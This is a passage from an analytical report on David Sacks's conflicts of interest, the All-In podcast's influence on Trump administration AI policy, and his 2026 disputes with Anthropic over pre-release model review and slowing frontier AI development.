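The reporters estimated ticket revenue by multiplying the $7,500 price by public estimates of attendance. Their totals imply that about 2,000 people paid in full in 2024 and 2,800 in 2025. Guests and discounts would lower the revenue in both years. The conference might also have grown without a host in the White House, since it was already popular before the election. But officials helped to attract attendees, and Sacks was entitled to a share of the ticket revenue.

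The Times did not address whether that share could violate the ban on paid speaking about current government assignments. If Sacks discussed AI policy at the conference and then took part of the ticket income, he came close to breaking that rule. Whether he broke it would depend on how All-In divides its profits, which is not public.

### Sacks, his defenders and his critics

While the Times was still reporting, Sacks had a defamation law firm send it threatening letters, according to Michigan Public. He said the paper had "willfully mischaracterized or ignored the facts". After publication, Sacks called the article a "nothing burger" and said it strung together anecdotes that did not support its headline, as quoted in TechCrunch's *New report examines how David Sacks might profit from Trump administration role*. The Times said it remained confident in its reporting.

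Sacks refused an interview with NPR but answered the charges on All-In. In remarks that Michigan Public carried, he said the job had "actually cost me a lot of money" rather than enriching him. He said he had sold stakes worth hundreds of millions of dollars in promising companies. His claim to have lost money is plausible, since anyone who sold xAI or Meta shares early in an AI boom may well have missed large gains. But missing those gains would not remove a conflict over the shares he kept, and nobody else can check the claim without dates or values for the sales.

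Dozens of technology executives defended Sacks on X. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, wrote that he had "never seen him sharper or more necessary", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also defended him. They know Sacks and the industry, but they are not neutral. OpenAI had spent months lobbying for the order against state AI laws that Sacks helped to win.

Shontell, Fortune's editor in chief, made a more careful case. She recalled the 2018 Senate hearing at which Orrin Hatch, then 84, asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook made money. She asked readers whether they would rather have someone like Hatch or an experienced investor in charge of AI policy. She accepted that Sacks and his friends would profit if he did his job well, and thought that was "probably a small price to pay" for competence. She also doubted that a man with $2 billion had gone to Washington mainly to make more.

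Her argument leaves out experts who sell their holdings and join the government full-time. She also asked for "radical transparency" from anyone close to the president, but filings without values or sale dates do not provide it.

Kathleen Clark, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis who specializes in government ethics, called the crypto waiver "graft" in July. In December she told NPR that both of Sacks's waivers were "sham ethics waivers", lacking the objective analysis that would protect the public, and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance". In the broadcast version by Allyn (2025), she said they gave Sacks "carte blanche" to influence AI policy.

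In *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*, Lisa Gilbert, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called on Sacks to resign and on Congress to investigate whether he had improperly benefited himself. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, also attacked Sacks's conflicts in the Times, but told NPR that his "bigger problem" was Sacks's judgment about the risks of AI.

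### A breach, a lawful conflict or an appearance

An official breaks section 208 if he knowingly works on a matter that affects his holdings without a valid waiver or exemption. No published evidence shows that Sacks did this. Clark, in comparing the waivers to a pardon, assumes that they protected him from prosecution, however poor their reasoning.

The summit is the least settled part of the dispute. According to published accounts, the waivers cover crypto and AI investments, not the podcast. Choosing All-In as host favored one business, and Sacks shared in its income. But a prosecutor would have to show that he made the choice as a government official and that All-In stood to gain from it, and no public document settles either point.

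A lawful conflict of interest is much easier to show. In the crypto waiver, the White House acknowledged that Sacks's work could change the value of his investments, but it permitted the work because it judged those investments too small to influence him. He also kept hundreds of software investments while promoting light regulation of AI.

The summit is the clearest case of an apparent conflict of interest. Wiles, who did not oppose the administration's AI policy, saw the problem before the event and insisted on a second host.

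Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury, a New Mexico Democrat, proposed a bill that would have required the ethics office to agree before the White House could issue such waivers. The bill, described in the press release *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation into Trump Crypto & AI* (2025), would also have made Sacks's financial disclosure public and forced him to recuse himself from more AI and crypto matters.

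## The show's influence after Sacks left the post in March 2026

Sacks announced his departure on 26 March 2026 in an interview with Bloomberg Television. He stayed on the podcast, at Craft and on the president's science council. He kept his direct access to Trump, which he used two months later to stop an executive order on AI.

### Why he left

Sacks said he left because he had used up his 130 days, and an administration official gave The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, the same reason. The press also offered two political explanations, Republican anger over his drive to block state AI laws and the Iran war. Bose noted in Reuters that Sacks had said earlier in March that the United States should "declare victory and get out", which few prominent people in the administration were willing to say.

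There is little direct evidence for either political explanation. Bose reported the Iran remark without saying that Sacks lost the job because of it. As for the state laws, the White House had published its framework for a single national AI law six days before he left, and he used the interview to promote it. The White House probably wouldn't have let him keep promoting the policy if it had wanted to distance itself from him over it. He said Congress could pass a bipartisan bill within months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026), but Congress had still passed no broad AI law by early October.

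### The science council

His remaining formal role was co-chair of the science council. The day before he resigned, the White House named other members, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Friedberg also has a seat, so half of the podcast's regular hosts advise the president on science. The council can only recommend policies, but Sacks told Bloomberg he could advise on a wider range of technology than he had as czar.

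The ethics rules for council members depend on their employment status. Section 208, the conflict-of-interest statute, has a separate waiver for special government employees who sit on federal advisory committees. The official who appoints such a member can waive a conflict by certifying that the government's need for the person's services outweighs it. This test can allow even a large investment, whereas Sacks's waivers as czar rested on a finding that his investments were too small to affect his work.

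### The order on reviewing new models

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, limited the release of a new model called Mythos. The model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company feared hackers could use it against critical infrastructure. The White House began to consider checking such models before release, and officials from several agencies spent weeks negotiating an executive order. Under the draft, companies could choose to give national security agencies access to their most advanced models for up to 90 days before release. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic and OpenAI both favored the plan.

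Trump was due to sign the AI order on Thursday 21 May. The fullest account is Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026), *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, in Politico. Sacks had taken part in a review of the order that week, and White House officials thought he would support it, but on Wednesday night he began to raise concerns. A senior White House official said that Sacks called the president on Thursday morning "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it". Some technology executives were already on their way to Washington for the signing ceremony.

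Sacks had told Trump that companies were already cooperating, and that federal reviews would slow them down and hurt the United States in its race with China. He also feared that a voluntary system might become mandatory. Trump told reporters that he had not liked "certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

This is good evidence of influence because the senior official knew the process from the inside, two other people supported the account, and Trump's public reason matched the argument Sacks had made to him in private. But Sacks was not the only person lobbying. Zuckerberg and Elon Musk also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Semafor reported that the campaign worked because it found allies at the National Economic Council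 and in the vice president's office. Four of the people who spoke to Politico also blamed the fact that several chief executives invited at short notice could not come.

Trump may not have needed much persuading either. One source told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that he "just hates regulation", and dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted". People throughout the industry use the word "doomer", so although it is a favorite on All-In, it does not show that the source got the idea from the podcast.

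Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed the order after all. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called the May draft "nearly identical". The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found two notable differences: the government would now get up to 30 days with a model instead of 90, and the commerce secretary had joined the officials to be consulted. The order also ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement" (quoted in UPI's *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence*). That clause addresses Sacks's fear of a compulsory system, but BGR did not count it as a notable change, so the May draft may have contained something similar.

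It is harder to credit Sacks with the cut from 90 days to 30 because the cause is unclear. The draft changed after he objected, but industry officials had separately asked for 14 days, and the law firm A&O Shearman read the final number as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions.

His broader argument, that the government had no need to review models before release, failed. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* described even the weaker order as a shift away from the administration's hands-off approach. Sacks's phone call to the president had delayed the policy by less than two weeks and perhaps helped to soften it. The published accounts of the May decision describe private calls and briefings, and attribute no role to the podcast.

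### September 2026

The podcast played a much more visible part in the next dispute. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". By 9 September his warnings were national news.

The hosts spent much of All-In's next episode, released on about 11 September, portraying the reaction to Coxon as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign, according to Basu (2026) in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, an analysis for Axios. In the following days, Sacks suggested that the resignation itself was "orchestrated", Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

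On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed it, as did Musk, who had lobbied against a voluntary review in May. These events could be explained without a conspiracy if a resignation set off a public argument and executives then tried to get ahead of it. Although the timing looked suspicious to people inclined to see a plan, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had little reason to arrange Coxon's accusation that they were endangering everyone.

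Trump called Huang on Monday 14 September while Huang was being interviewed on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, and Huang put him on speakerphone. In video of the call quoted in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026), Trump told him, "The robots will not be taking over," and said, "The whole thing is a hoax." He said alarm about AI helped people who did not want it to succeed, who might be "political people" or China. He also praised data centers and called AI "the oil of the next 20, 25 years". The audience responded noisily.

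Huang agreed with Trump on the phone and said that the president had seen through the complexities of the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). Elsewhere in the interview, he rejected predictions that AI could end the world as "not grounded in science" and said the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety. But he also said that Coxon had shown "great courage", that organizations should take whistleblowers seriously, and that a company should pause or pace its work if it felt out of control.

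Three days after the hosts described an organized campaign, Huang, their most important guest, praised the man who had triggered it. Huang had strong commercial reasons not to praise him. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4 percent that day as investors worried that a slowdown would reduce spending on AI.

The call shows how closely Trump's views matched those of the hosts, who also dismissed the warnings as the work of people with a hidden purpose. It does not show that he got the idea from them. He could have heard it directly from Sacks or from Huang, or reached it alone, given his reported dislike of regulation. The podcast did give him a place to express it, in front of a friendly crowd and cameras.

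While Trump was calling the danger a hoax, senior officials in his administration were planning possible guardrails. They had met almost daily in recent months, Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reported on 17 September. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of the largest AI companies signed voluntary safety standards, which included internal and outside reviews of the companies' work. The standards were not legally binding, as the headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* indicates. Sacks could accept them because they created no new law, but Trump's decision to sign them was hard to reconcile with his claim that the danger was a hoax.

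### The quarrel with Anthropic

Sacks had been suspicious of Anthropic for almost a year by then. In October 2025, while still AI czar, he responded on X to an essay by Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, about the dangers of AI. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when a company shapes rules to its own advantage. Sacks's theory was that Anthropic frightened the public to get rules that it could afford to follow and startups could not.

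Amodei answered in a company statement a week later. He said that Anthropic had no reason to harm startups because they were among its most important customers, and that the California safety law it had supported was written to exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The exemption counts against Sacks's theory, because a company that wants to burden small rivals with rules would not usually ask for them to be exempt.

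By June 2026, hostility toward Anthropic had spread well beyond Sacks. The libertarian R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) quotes the institute's Adam Thierer, who generally opposes heavy regulation of AI, as saying that the administration's priorities seemed to have shifted to "first and foremost taking down Anthropic". Sacks had attacked the company first, but that alone doesn't prove he turned the administration against it.

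In July, Sacks made a new version of the charge on All-In, about open models, which anyone can download and modify. Some critics wanted to treat Chinese open models as tainted by stolen intellectual property. Sacks said this would "put a dagger through the heart of the entire American open source ecosystem" and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition", according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He pointed out that the American companies Cursor and Thinking Machines had both built on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. He argued that no data goes back to China once a company runs such a model on its own machines.

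The technical point is sound, and Anthropic does sell models that compete with free ones. But Sacks also had an interest, because he was still a partner at Craft, and software companies like the ones it backs benefit from cheap models. His position was also surprising, since he had spent 2025 warning that almost any restraint on American AI would let China win.

His reply to Amodei's September essay was his most developed argument. The companies at the frontier could slow down whenever they liked, he wrote on X, and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". The "easiest way not to build superintelligence" was for them "to agree not to build it". He opposed what he thought they wanted in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, listed two demands that he rejected:

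- **A suspension of antitrust law.** Sacks said the companies wanted this "so you can form a cartel".
- **A government approval process.** He said it would replace product liability, the law that lets people sue over defective products. In his view, liability and market pressure already disciplined AI companies.

He also questioned the independence of METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

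Sacks was calling Altman and Amodei's bluff, but some reporters took the reply for agreement. NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) said that Sacks had "backed" the two men's warnings. In the same week, he said "I think this is becoming a panic" in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

Sacks is right that no law forces a company to train a bigger model, and a single company can stop tomorrow. His argument is weaker for several companies at once, because competitors that agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. His advice that the two chief executives should "agree" could therefore lead them into the legal problem he told them to stop raising. Liability is also limited, because it compensates people after a harm and deters a company only from harms that leave someone able to sue and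 a company able to pay.

Amodei answered that competition makes restraint difficult. In the September essay, he wrote that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make the risks worse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with that sentence but not with Amodei's claim to lead. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a possible $30 trillion market. Karpf shared Sacks's distrust of the company's motives but drew the opposite conclusion, that the industry should not be allowed to police itself.

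At the end of November 2026, Amodei did some of what Sacks had suggested. He announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, without waiting for any law. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If the estimate is roughly right, one company can do very little to slow the field by delaying its own training.

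In the same essay, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and giving the government power to block risky training. Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". The charge is hard to disprove, because large companies nearly always cope with regulation better than small ones. But the power to block training would apply to Anthropic before almost anyone else, since few other companies train models as advanced as its own.

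### Does the show's network run AI policy?

Basu made the largest claim for the podcast's importance in his article of 23 September, arguing that its "tech-investor network now feeds ideas and talent directly into the White House".

There is strong evidence that people connected to the show remained influential. Besides Sacks and Friedberg on the council, he cited Brad Gerstner, an investor who often fills in on the show and helped conceive Trump Accounts, the administration's investment accounts for children. Palihapitiya was among those rumored for a new AI czar job that Trump had just announced. Sacks had also approved of a political operation worth more than $100 million to support Trump's AI agenda in the midterm elections and punish candidates who wanted tougher rules.

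The evidence about ideas is weaker. Many of the people Basu named would have had Trump's attention without the podcast. Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang run some of the world's largest companies, and by some accounts Musk and Zuckerberg did as much as Sacks to stop the May order. Axios, Basu's own outlet, had reported in *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) that Sacks was stepping back from daily work by June, that Krishnan was about to leave, and that influence was moving to a broader group including Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The show may be better described as a place where this network meets and talks in public than as the source of its power.

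Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, told Basu that Trump had always heard a range of views from experts in different fields, and that his open line to technology leaders had widened America's lead. The first claim is partly true, since Altman and Amodei have had a hearing too, and their companies supported the May draft. But Desai did not deny that the hosts and their friends had unusual access. That access mattered in the events of 21 May, when a few phone calls undid overnight what officials had spent weeks negotiating.

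Calacanis often criticized Trump over Iran and inflation, so the podcast was never simply a mouthpiece for the president. But Basu found that Calacanis broadly agreed with his co-hosts about how revolutionary AI was, and a person could listen to the show without hearing much of a case for stricter AI rules.

The choice of the new czar was a fair test of the thesis, and the result was mixed. On 4 October Trump passed over Palihapitiya and named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence. Clayton was a former federal prosecutor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, not an investor from the show's circle. CBS News had reported two days earlier, in *Trump likely to pick Jay Clayton for AI czar, sources say*, that he might keep his intelligence job as well. Trump put him in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies,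 consumers and religious groups, among others.

Yet the policy hardly changed. Clayton had told CNBC in September that other countries would keep developing AI if America paused, and that no American should think a pause was "a good strategy". Two other members of the force also came from Silicon Valley: Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at Andreessen's firm, and Emil Michael, a former senior executive at Uber. By October Trump could hear the hosts' views from many people, including his own intelligence chief, so Palihapitiya's failure to get the job does not count heavily against Basu.

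Basu also reported a fear inside AI laboratories that people would treat warnings about catastrophic risk as anti-Trump politics, and that safety would become another test of party loyalty. He named nobody who held this fear, but it is easy to understand, because the president had called the risk a hoax at the conference of a podcast whose hosts raised money for him, and a large political fund was ready to oppose candidates who disagreed.

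Republican voters had not followed. In a May poll by the Future of Life Institute, 79 percent of them wanted the government to test AI models before release, and 87 percent wanted it to be able to block a model that threatened national security. The institute campaigns for such rules and is one of the groups Sacks had attacked on the show, so its poll may overstate support. But in the same week, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed an open letter urging the president to test and approve powerful models before release.
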